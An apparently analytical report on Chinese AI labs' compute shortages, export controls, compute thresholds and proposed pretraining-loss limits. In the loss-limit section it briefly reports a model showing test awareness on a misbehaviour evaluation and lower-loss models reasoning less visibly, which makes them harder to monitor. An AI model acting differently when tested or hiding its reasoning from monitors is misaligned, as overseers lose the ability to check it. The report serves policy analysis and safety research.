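DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave the most detailed account of the shortage at an investor meeting whose minutes circulated in July 2026. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and trailed the leading American companies by 12 to 18 months. Liang estimated that today's largest models have about 800 billion active parameters, while China's best have tens of billions. He said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model with 800 billion even if it spent all its new funding on compute.

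Liang's claim is reasonable if he meant a run with much more data, or the experiments as well as the final run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and took about 10^25 FLOP to pretrain, so by a rough calculation a model with 800 billion active parameters, trained on the same text, would take about 1.6 × 10^26. At $2.5 million per 10^24 FLOP, the rental rate in Denain and Wu's method, that run would cost $400 million, or about 5 per cent of the $7.4 billion DeepSeek had raised in May. If the amount of text grew in proportion to the model, the cost would be about $6.7 billion, close to the whole sum. But even the $400 million run would occupy all 20,000 of DeepSeek's chips for about a year, so the number of chips looks like at least as big an obstacle as the price.

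Liang is less worried about experiments in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, a translation of an unconfirmed recording. He says that exploratory research "needs very few" chips and depends mainly on ideas. This fits Barnett's finding that many important methods took little compute to discover. Liang's remark doesn't cover the compute needed to test a promising idea at scale, where a small stock of chips should limit a lab most.

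Liang also said half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on labelling data, which means preparing high-quality examples for training. He first called labelling too expensive for a company with DeepSeek's capital, but later said the limit was time and neither more money nor more chips would speed it up. Some of DeepSeek's lag may therefore be unrelated to compute.

Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), has warned that the gap with American labs may be widening. His warning is about results, and compute is only one possible explanation for them.

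Executives were more specific about the November rule. Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expected the next version of its Hunyuan model to take longer to train and said of the rule, "It sets everyone back in China." Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, saw no effect on its cloud business, which mostly runs existing models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, thought it too early to judge the effect on its Qwen models, but warned that growth in cloud revenue could slow from 53 per cent over the past year to between 30 and 45 per cent before recovering by 2028.

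| Sign of shortage | Use of compute | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's caps | Serving users | The service is free, and demand had nearly quadrupled in two months |
| Z.ai's late GLM-5.5 | Training | Distillation safeguards caused part of the delay |
| Moonshot's longer release intervals | Training, and probably experiments | A forecast that assumes it loses all overseas compute |
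| Liang's remarks | Training | Unconfirmed, and made to investors |
| Tencent's slower Hunyuan | Training | Tencent gave no length for the delay |
| Alibaba's slower cloud growth | Mainly serving customers | A forecast, and Tencent expects no such effect |

Tencent and DeepSeek differ over serving users partly because China's chips are unevenly spread. DeepSeek's 20,000 H-series equivalents are less than 1 per cent of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated for all Chinese organisations. Liang complained that too many Chinese companies were building the same kind of model and splitting the country's resources. More chips for China would therefore not necessarily ease DeepSeek's shortage.

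### Why Chinese chips have not filled the gap

Tencent is considering giving Chinese suppliers up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026). Whether it can get equivalent computing power for the money depends on how many chips those suppliers can make and how well the chips work for training.

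Manufacturing is the first difficulty. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so more of their chips are faulty. Blablová and Rahman (2025) reported in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that under half the chips made by SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, worked, compared with about 90 per cent at Taiwan's TSMC. If a batch costs the same to make at both companies, each working chip from SMIC costs at least 1.8 times as much. Each one also takes nearly twice as much factory capacity to make.

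AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory to supply data as fast as they can process it. Huawei's 910C could move 3.2 terabytes a second between memory and processor, while Nvidia's B200 could move 8. The United States already restricts exports of this memory to China. According to AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026), Washington is considering further limits on memory and chip-making equipment. Those limits would do more lasting damage than the rule on remote access, because they would restrict the supply that Chinese companies are now turning to.

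Software is the third difficulty. Nvidia's CUDA, the software for programming its chips, is twelve years older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Developers complained to Blablová and Rahman's sources of crashes and poor documentation in CANN, and Huawei sent engineers to large customers to help move their training code. Crashes matter much more in training, where a fault in one chip can halt a run that uses thousands, than in serving, where a failed server loses a few conversations. Many Chinese teams therefore used Huawei's chips to run models and saved their Nvidia chips for training. As of July 2025, the training runs that Huawei had disclosed on its own chips used only several thousand of them.

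Huawei's chip output has grown from a low base. The company reportedly made 200,000 of its 910B chips in 2024 and aimed for 400,000 of the 910 series in 2025. The estimate cited earlier for 2026, equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, is about 210,000 to 530,000 910Cs when the chips are compared by their speed in 16-bit arithmetic. In DeepSeek's tests, a 910C reached about 60 per cent of an H100's performance. On that basis, Huawei's 2026 output could equip six to sixteen companies with as much compute as DeepSeek had in July. That would support several good labs, though it is little compared with what the leading American companies use.

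There are many reports of progress, most of them from people with chips to sell:

- Alibaba's Wu said that chips from its T-Head division could already support the training of very large models, but he expected production to ramp up only in 2027 or 2028. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange.
- Moore Threads, a Chinese chip designer, is developing a cluster of 100,000 chips and advertises compatibility with CUDA, according to Yicai's *Hard-Tech AI Leaders Post Earnings Beat* (2026).
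- Huawei has published plans for three new series of Ascend chips by 2028, which Sun (2025) describes. Its strategy is to link many chips into a "supernode" that works as a single large machine.

Liang is a somewhat better witness because he is a customer. According to the minutes, he considered Huawei's 950 SuperPod comparable with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price, and expected the main software problems to be solved within a year. He saw production capacity as the main constraint. A supernode can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and China can probably supply the electricity, since *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates it as the leader in energy. But using more chips per system makes the shortage of production capacity worse.

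A leading model whose developer documented a full training run on Chinese chips would be better evidence of progress. Wu's timetable implies that Alibaba will not have enough Chinese chips to set its own pace until at least 2027.

### Chips or money?

Chinese labs might have few chips because they can't pay for more. In Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026), Tian and Wright forecast that China's capital spending on AI would double to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026. They put the country's build-out at only 15 to 20 per cent of the American level. According to Stan's *China's AI financing gap* (2026), the forecast covers 13 listed companies, and revenue from their AI labs pays for less than 8 per cent of the spending. Wright expects financing to be "probably more decisive" than export controls in the long run.

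American technology companies have a large financial advantage by several measures. Four US giants invested 5.36 trillion yuan over five years, 8.5 times as much as seven leading Chinese internet companies, according to an article translated in ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised more than ten times as much as all Chinese AI start-ups, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, though the data come from two sources that use different methods. American companies can also borrow more easily, according to an analysis by the credit-rating agency Moody's in Caixin Global's *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail US Peers* (2026).

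Low spending does not show that money is the constraint, however, because a company that is not allowed to buy chips also spends less. A simple model separates the two:

chips obtained = the smaller of (budget ÷ price) and (chips available)

Suppose a lab has $1 billion and chips cost $40,000 each, so it can afford 25,000. If sellers can supply only 15,000, the lab has $400 million left over, and more money would not get it more chips. If sellers can supply 40,000, the lab's budget is the limit. Now suppose export controls force the lab to buy from smugglers at $80,000 per chip. It can then afford only 12,500 and seems to be short of money, although the controls caused the shortage.

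Big Chinese cloud providers' capital spending was 50 per cent of their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 71 per cent for their American counterparts, according to UBS figures in Yicai's *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*. A shortage of chips would explain why the Chinese companies didn't spend more, but so would doubts about whether AI would be profitable.

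Money was tighter for China's big technology companies by late 2026. Tencent's capital spending rose more than sixfold in a year to 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, though part of the increase may have been a rush to buy before the rules tightened. That spending was 39 per cent of Tencent's revenue and more than its net profit. Stan reports that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent now have negative cash flows, and that an index of Chinese technology shares has fallen 43 per cent since July.

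But China's spending was also catching up. BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland research institute, cites a Rhodium estimate that US companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese companies did in 2025. If that figure is comparable with Rhodium's 15 to 20 per cent figure for the build-out, the ratio has since fallen to between five and seven. A lack of money alone would not explain why labs complained more about compute while the spending gap was shrinking. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes funding as arriving faster than the industry can absorb it.

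Chinese companies do not seem to lack buildings either. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data-centre capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. That is over 40 per cent of the American total, a much larger share than China has of AI compute. But chips are the most expensive part of an AI data centre, so a company short of money might also leave its data centres half empty.

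DeepSeek's history gives mixed evidence on whether money or chip supply limits its computing power. Most of its 20,000 chips arrived in the two months before the July minutes, soon after its first outside funding round closed in late May. This suggests that a lack of money had been holding it back. In October it reportedly raised another 105.5 billion yuan, yet a month later it was rationing free users. Either too few chips were for sale or the new ones had not yet arrived.

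### Demand and incentives

American labs run short of compute too, and they also limit free use. Chips appear to be scarce worldwide. The Business Times reports that renting a B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November. Adjusted for speed, that is about $2.85 an hour for the equivalent of an H100. This is near the top of the $1.50 to $3 range that Denain and Wu used for 2024 and 2025, even though computing usually gets cheaper over time. Rationing alone therefore cannot show that export controls are working. But an American lab can outbid other customers for the chips it needs, whereas a Chinese lab may be unable to buy them legally at any price.

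Executives may also exaggerate. Liang was speaking to investors, and a founder who wants money for chips has good reason to stress how few he has. His estimate that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind is well above CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 Pro. But he was not trying to influence the public. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round within days of the remarks spreading online. He also told the same investors that some of DeepSeek's most important research hardly needs chips, which would weaken a request for money to buy them.

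Chinese executives seem less likely to be stressing scarcity to persuade Washington to loosen the controls, since calling the controls useless would be a better argument for that. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wanted to sell chips in China, argued in 2025 that China was close behind. Scarcity is a better argument for subsidies from Beijing.

Chip makers have the opposite incentive. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, predicted an oversupply of computing power in November 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025). Tencent and Alibaba also want to reassure their shareholders, so their claims that Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's are somewhat less credible. Lau's admission that training will slow is more credible because it could only worry investors. Tencent's plan to redirect its Nvidia budget, if it goes ahead, would be even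 better evidence, because a company that has money for Nvidia chips but can't spend it is short of chips.

### What would separate a chip constraint from a funding constraint

The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when either money or supply changes and the other stays the same.

| Change | If chips are the limit | If money is the limit | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
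| A lab raises a large sum | It gets few extra chips, or pays much more for them | Its stock of chips grows soon afterwards | DeepSeek's grew after May; the effect of October's round is not yet clear |
| Washington allows more sales | Labs buy at once | Purchases barely change | No H200s had arrived by late February 2026, and China had set its own conditions |
| Washington closes off supply | Labs that were renting abroad slow down | Labs that could not afford to rent are unaffected | Tencent and Moonshot expect slower training |
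| Investors withdraw | Little change until budgets fall below what is for sale | Purchases fall quickly | Chinese technology shares have dropped, but spending was still rising in the third quarter |

Rental prices suggest that Chinese companies had the money to rent advanced chips. When a rule shuts some customers out of a market, the price should fall only if they had been able and willing to pay. The hourly price of renting a B300 chip fell by 7 per cent between the end of October and late November, and Asian data centres began approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. But one price over less than a month is weak evidence, and some of the fall may have come before the rule.

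The November rule is the best natural experiment so far, because its timing owed relatively little to Chinese labs' success. Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, writes that it came in the wake of Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive after a scandal, although some policymakers already regarded remote rental as a loophole. The rule sharpens the earlier comparison between labs that rent computing power abroad and labs that don't. If chips are the main constraint, the labs that rented should fall behind the others during 2027, even if both groups have similar funding.

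The simultaneous crackdown on distillation complicates that comparison, because a lab that rented computing power abroad may also have lost access to American models' answers. The most informative cases would be labs that relied on rented computing power or distillation, but not both. Identifying them requires knowing where each company trains its models and how much American output it has used, and Chinese labs now have more reason to keep that information secret.

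## What adaptation does to compute thresholds and forecasts

A legal threshold on training compute does not limit how many chips labs can buy, so it gives them much less reason to change their behavior than an export control does. The threshold can still become a less reliable indicator of capability. Algorithmic progress allows the same number of operations to produce a more capable model each year, regardless of how developers respond to the rule. Developers may also adapt to the rule by changing how they train models or count compute. Lucas warned about this kind of adaptation, which past data predict poorly, although they are a fair guide to the effect of algorithmic progress.

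### How fast a fixed threshold drifts

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a each year, a tenfold fall takes

12 × ln(10) / ln(a) months

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts a between 3 and 60.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | From 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | From 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP (one A100 chip running for a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 25 months | 8 years |
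| 6x | 15 months | 5 years |
| 60x | 7 months | 2 years |

The highest rates measure catch-up. They may be the right ones for a regulator worried about a dangerous capability, who needs to know the least compute needed to reach it, including by imitation. The last column is probably too pessimistic, since the scale-dependent methods that Gundlach and colleagues studied help small training runs much less than large ones.

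Developers can now train much more capable models below the EU's compute threshold than they could when the AI Act came into force in August 2024, 28 months ago. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP then would take about 8 × 10^23 now at the 3x annual rate, and 1.5 × 10^23 at 6x. If ten times the compute adds about 10 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best model a developer can train just under a fixed threshold improves by 5 to 8 points a year.

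As training budgets grow and chips get cheaper, more developers exceed a fixed compute threshold, so it covers increasingly ordinary models. It also excludes increasingly capable models trained with less compute.

### Have labs trained to stay under a threshold?

A threshold should change the behaviour only of developers who were planning to train close to it. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and a lab plans to use 1.2 × 10^25. Cutting the run to just under the threshold would lower its model's score by less than one ECI point, which the lab might accept to avoid the paperwork. A lab planning to use 5 × 10^25 would lose 7 points, about half a year of progress at the pace of a leading American lab, and would be very unlikely to accept that to avoid some safety tests.

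To detect this kind of response, economists who study taxes look for bunching, where unusually many people report incomes just below the point at which a higher tax begins. The equivalent here would be a cluster of models just under 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP and a gap just above, appearing only after a government announced the rule. Drift would not produce this pattern. But bunching would be hard to see in today's data, because compute estimates for closed models can be wrong by a factor of three or more.

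Compute thresholds are an unlikely reason for the size of GPT-5's training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 in 2025 than for its predecessor, and Epoch AI estimates that the total stayed below 10^26. But President Trump had revoked the federal threshold in January 2025, and California's took effect five months after GPT-5 came out. Transformer's explanation is that even the richest companies need time to build data centres for ever larger runs.

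The other case is Anthropic, which trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations while California's threshold was in force. But many of those models used far less, and a company trying to avoid the threshold would have no reason to stay so far below it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also asked for a lower threshold of 10^25, according to 机器之心, which would cover more of its own models. Neither case suggests that a threshold changed how a lab trained its models, whereas DeepSeek's engineers say explicitly that chip restrictions shaped their cluster.

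It would be cheaper for a developer to change its reported compute than its training. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU and US rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. No government has an independent technical way to check these figures, or to tell whether a developer got round a threshold by distilling a model or splitting a run between data centres. Software can recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it on users who disguise their work.

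Chips that securely count their own operations would be more reliable. One estimate that Ansari cites is that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Even the fastest schedule would take five and a half years. At the 3x yearly rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 400-fold in that time, so a model trained with the compute set by today's thresholds would be far more capable by the time regulators could measure compute properly.

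### The case against thresholds and the case for them

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) observed that none of the policies that set thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 justified its number. She argued that thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Better data, better training methods and more computing at inference were making small models more capable. Researchers were also bad at predicting which abilities would appear at which scale, so nobody could tell whether a threshold was set at the right level.

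Hooker's most striking examples are small models that beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. As an argument about compute, this example is weaker than it looks. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used only 3.5 trillion, so Falcon took only about five times as much compute to train.

As a replacement, Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts each year to catch a fixed percentile of new models, along with a risk index that combines several measures. A percentile threshold would not drift in the same way, but it would catch the same share of models each year, whether all of them were harmless or most were dangerous. Developers also could not know where the threshold was until their rivals had released their models.

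Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised real difficulties but misjudged what thresholds are for. They see a threshold as only a first filter, and think any precautions it triggers should be removable if tests show that a model is safe. They also accepted that algorithmic progress would weaken the link between a given threshold and a given risk, though they thought this might happen gradually.

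A compute threshold could be a bad measure of risk and still be a useful first filter, so both sides could be right. Missing a dangerous model is the worse mistake, because perhaps nobody will test it at all, whereas flagging a harmless one only requires its developer to run some tests. Heim and Koessler's case is therefore strong only while the most worrying models are above the threshold.

That is no longer true of the American threshold, as the Claude models of 2026 show. The EU's lower threshold does better with American models but has already missed some strong Chinese ones. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and came close to OpenAI's o1. Kimi K2 Thinking took about the same and scored within five ECI points of GPT-5, the leading model of the time. The labs that can most easily stay under a FLOP threshold are those that get the most from each operation or that distil, and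 these are the labs that chip controls push to use less compute. Export controls can therefore make a threshold less reliable even if nobody reacts to the threshold itself.

Proposals to change the compute thresholds disagree on whether to raise or lower them. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly, while Anthropic wants the American one lowered to 10^25. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that 10^25 is a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure made the 10^27 figure look much too high, at least for most Claude models.

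Sacks's point about the future is stronger. In an October post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he warned that a bill with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". At the rental rates Denain and Wu used, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $25 million, which a well-funded start-up can already afford.

The disagreement is partly about aims. A threshold meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous capability has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to catch only the industry's leaders has to follow their training budgets, which have mostly risen. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that it was not obvious whether thresholds should rise or fall, and suggested combining compute with capability tests or the number of users as compute became a worse guide.

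Lucas thought people's responses to a policy were predictable only when they understood the policy rule, so how a compute threshold changes matters too. The EU can update its threshold, but the AI Act contains no formula for doing so. A published schedule, such as dividing the threshold by three each year, would let developers plan and let outsiders forecast how developers would respond. This schedule would also quickly bring more models under the rules. After one year the threshold would be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the size of DeepSeek-V3's training run.

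### When a threshold becomes a ban

Reporting requirements are easy to meet, so labs may react more strongly to stricter thresholds than they have to thresholds so far. Barnett considers an international agreement that would ban training runs above a certain size and gather AI chips into monitored data centres. Under such a ban, better algorithms would be the only legal way to build a more capable model, so efficiency research would become far more valuable.

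Barnett expects algorithmic progress to weaken the limit in two ways. Developers could train dangerous models in monitored data centres without exceeding it, and eventually on clusters too small to monitor. Governments could respond by lowering the limit and inspecting smaller clusters, but researchers would still know the more efficient methods, and Barnett considers this kind of weakening almost impossible to reverse. The proposed agreement therefore also restricts research that would undermine the limit. Barnett thinks a restriction of this kind would be necessary to hold AI back for more than a few months, but would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

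Barnett warns that governments that saw a ban coming might stockpile chips beforehand, as companies did with equipment in Lucas's tax example. Compute would then grow fastest just before the ban, and anyone who used those months as a baseline would overestimate its effect.

### Limits on pretraining loss

In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic debated what to measure instead of compute. Both companies favour "pacing", their term for deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November, during the debate, Anthropic's chief executive called for laws that include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

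On 22 November, OpenAI's Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the error a model makes in predicting text before any reinforcement learning. It has an advantage over compute because it reflects better algorithms and data as well as bigger training runs. It also sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't reach a ceiling as benchmarks do, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins.

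Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, and expected powerful new capabilities at a loss between about 0.70 and 0.68. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model has a loss of 0.732. If these losses use natural logarithms, a model at 0.761 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.1 equally likely continuations. At 0.69, the number would be 2.0.

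A common limit on loss works only if labs measure loss in the same unit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two labs' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. One lab divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and gets a loss of 0.90 per token, while the other divides it into 1,300 and gets 0.69, which seems to put it in Pachocki's danger zone. Measuring loss per character would remove this particular problem, as long as all labs used the same text.

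Kaplan answered on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures and three objections, one of which is that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table pairs the two companies' loss figures with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, as 机器之心 reports them. Each company measures loss on its own data, so loss can only be compared between models from the same company.

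| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
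| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss hardly changed, but capability rose by 22 points, which would normally take a 150-fold increase in compute. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much stronger o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a low loss guarantees a minimum level of capability but sets no maximum.

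Loss still separates the models of 2024 from those of late 2026, though earlier research had found an even closer link between loss and capability. Du (2024) showed that models of different sizes with the same loss did equally well on a range of tasks. But those models all shared the same data, architecture and way of dividing text into tokens, and reinforcement learning has since changed how models are trained.

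Kaplan's next objection applies Goodhart's law. A developer can make loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how training winds down, and still have an equally good model after reinforcement learning. Customers never see the loss, so nobody would complain. To make a model look worse on a broad capability index, the developer would have to either sell a worse product or lie to auditors. In the lender example from Hennessy and Goodhart's model of manipulation, borrowers would manipulate ten times as much if doing so became ten times cheaper.

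Kaplan also predicts that a limit on pretraining would push labs to apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. They might even slip ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit would not count it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another response, also from Anthropic's post, which is that labs could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

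### A Lucas-type prediction made before the policy

The prediction about reinforcement learning has the same form as Lucas's argument. The limit is the policy rule, and a lab's decision about how to divide its effort between pretraining and reinforcement learning depends on that rule. Labs made the choices behind the table when nothing discouraged them from lowering their loss.

Suppose a lab's models gain 14 points a year, 8 from pretraining and 6 from reinforcement learning, and a limit then stops all progress in pretraining. A forecaster who had fitted a line of capability against pretraining loss would expect no further progress, while one who knew how much each method contributed would expect 6 points a year. If the lab moves its compute and its best researchers to reinforcement learning and raises the gains there from 6 points to 10, its total progress falls from 14 points a year to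 10, a drop of less than a third.

Economists mostly applied the Lucas critique to the Phillips curve after governments had tried to exploit it. Kaplan's version of the critique comes before any lab has adopted a loss limit, so later events can test it. OpenAI's history shows that the substitution is at least possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came after pretraining. But no loss limit caused that shift, and reinforcement learning may not sustain progress for another three years, since its returns may level off.

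Kaplan thinks the substitution would be dangerous as well as ineffective. Four recent Claude models that went through the same later training scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 on an automated test for misbehaviour, where lower is better. Larger pretrained models scored better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the best-scoring model, Fable 5.2, also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. But OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

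The two companies' positions are closer than they appear in the exchange, because Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A capability index would be harder to game than loss, but a lab close to a limit on its ECI score could still game it by neglecting the skills the benchmarks test and working on others its customers value.

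### Forecasting a lab's response

Forecasters can't avoid the Lucas critique by collecting more data from before a policy. They can include the response in the forecast. Let g be the yearly growth factor of a lab's training compute and a the yearly improvement in its algorithms. A simple way to write the response is

ln(a after) = ln(a before) + φ × (ln(g before) − ln(g after))

where φ is the share of the lost compute growth that faster algorithmic progress makes up for. If φ is 1, the restriction has no effect on capability. If φ is 0, research carries on as before, and if φ is negative, research slows down as well.

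The table applies this to a lab that starts seven months behind the leader and whose compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year. It assumes that algorithms improved threefold a year before the slowdown, that research responds to it immediately, and that the leader continues at the old pace.

| φ | Response to the restriction | New yearly improvement in algorithms | ECI points gained a year | Lag after one year |
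|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | Research slows in proportion to compute | 1.7x | 5.4 | 13 months |
| 0 | Research is unaffected | 3x | 7.8 | 10 months |
| 0.4 | Scarcity speeds research up | 4x | 9.0 | 9 months |
| 1 | Research makes up the whole loss | 6x | 10.8 | 7 months |

A forecaster who gives these rows probabilities of 40, 40, 15 and 5 per cent should expect a lag of 11 months. Forecasters who choose different probabilities can see that they disagree about φ and look for evidence on it.

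The same approach helps with forecasts of voluntary limits. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that capping research on AI capabilities at 15 per cent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In one of its examples, a company starts with 64 per cent of its compute on this research. If progress depends on compute alone, the cap would cut research to less than a quarter of its former speed. If labour also counts, as in Tadepalli's formula, research would continue at about half speed. Companies would also have a reason to relabel capabilities research as something else, which is why Larsen and Dean want independent auditors to verify how compute is used.

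### Estimating before and after a rule

Once a rule is in force, forecasters should estimate the trend separately for the periods before and after it. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, did something similar with OpenAI's figures, fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's released models would enter Pachocki's danger zone in spring 2027 at the recent rate, or in late 2029 at the older one.

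The breakpoint in this example falls within weeks of 15 January 2026, when Washington relaxed its policy on selling H200 chips to China, but that change can't have improved OpenAI's pretraining. The US government made at least five major changes to its chip rules between October 2022 and November 2026, and about a third of that period lies within two months of one of them. A forecaster who finds a break first and then looks for a cause will therefore often find a rule change nearby. It is safer to set the break date from the rule, allow for the months it takes to train a model, and check whether labs the rule doesn't cover changed at the same time.

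Detecting a rule's effect also takes time. Suppose Chinese labs release eight notable models in the year before a rule and eight in the year after, and each score strays from the trend by about 2.5 ECI points. The difference between the two slopes would have to exceed about 7.5 points a year to stand out from chance. The restriction in the table above slows the lab by at most 5.4 points a year, which would be too little to detect. With two years and sixteen models on each side, a difference of about 2.8 points a year would be enough, which could reveal all but the mildest slowdown. On that basis, the effect of the November 2026 rule on rented chips won't be statistically clear until late 2028, and only if no other major rule changes in the meantime.

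Forecasters should also write down in advance what would change their minds, because almost any result can be explained afterwards as adaptation.

| Rule | Sign that developers adapted | Sign that they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP | Models cluster just below the line after the announcement | Models spread smoothly across the line |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Loss stops short of the limit while capability keeps rising and reinforcement learning takes a larger share of compute | Capability slows along with loss |
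| Rule on chips rented abroad | Labs that used to rent improve their algorithms faster than labs that didn't | Both groups' algorithms improve at the same rate |

Good forecasts of this kind have a number and a date. The two analysts who disagreed about catch-up rates in December 2025 gave both when they predicted how far the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2 would fall within a year. Those predictions are due this month. To settle them, somebody has to find the model that matches V3.2 with the least compute and work out how much it used, including the compute used to train any model it learned from.
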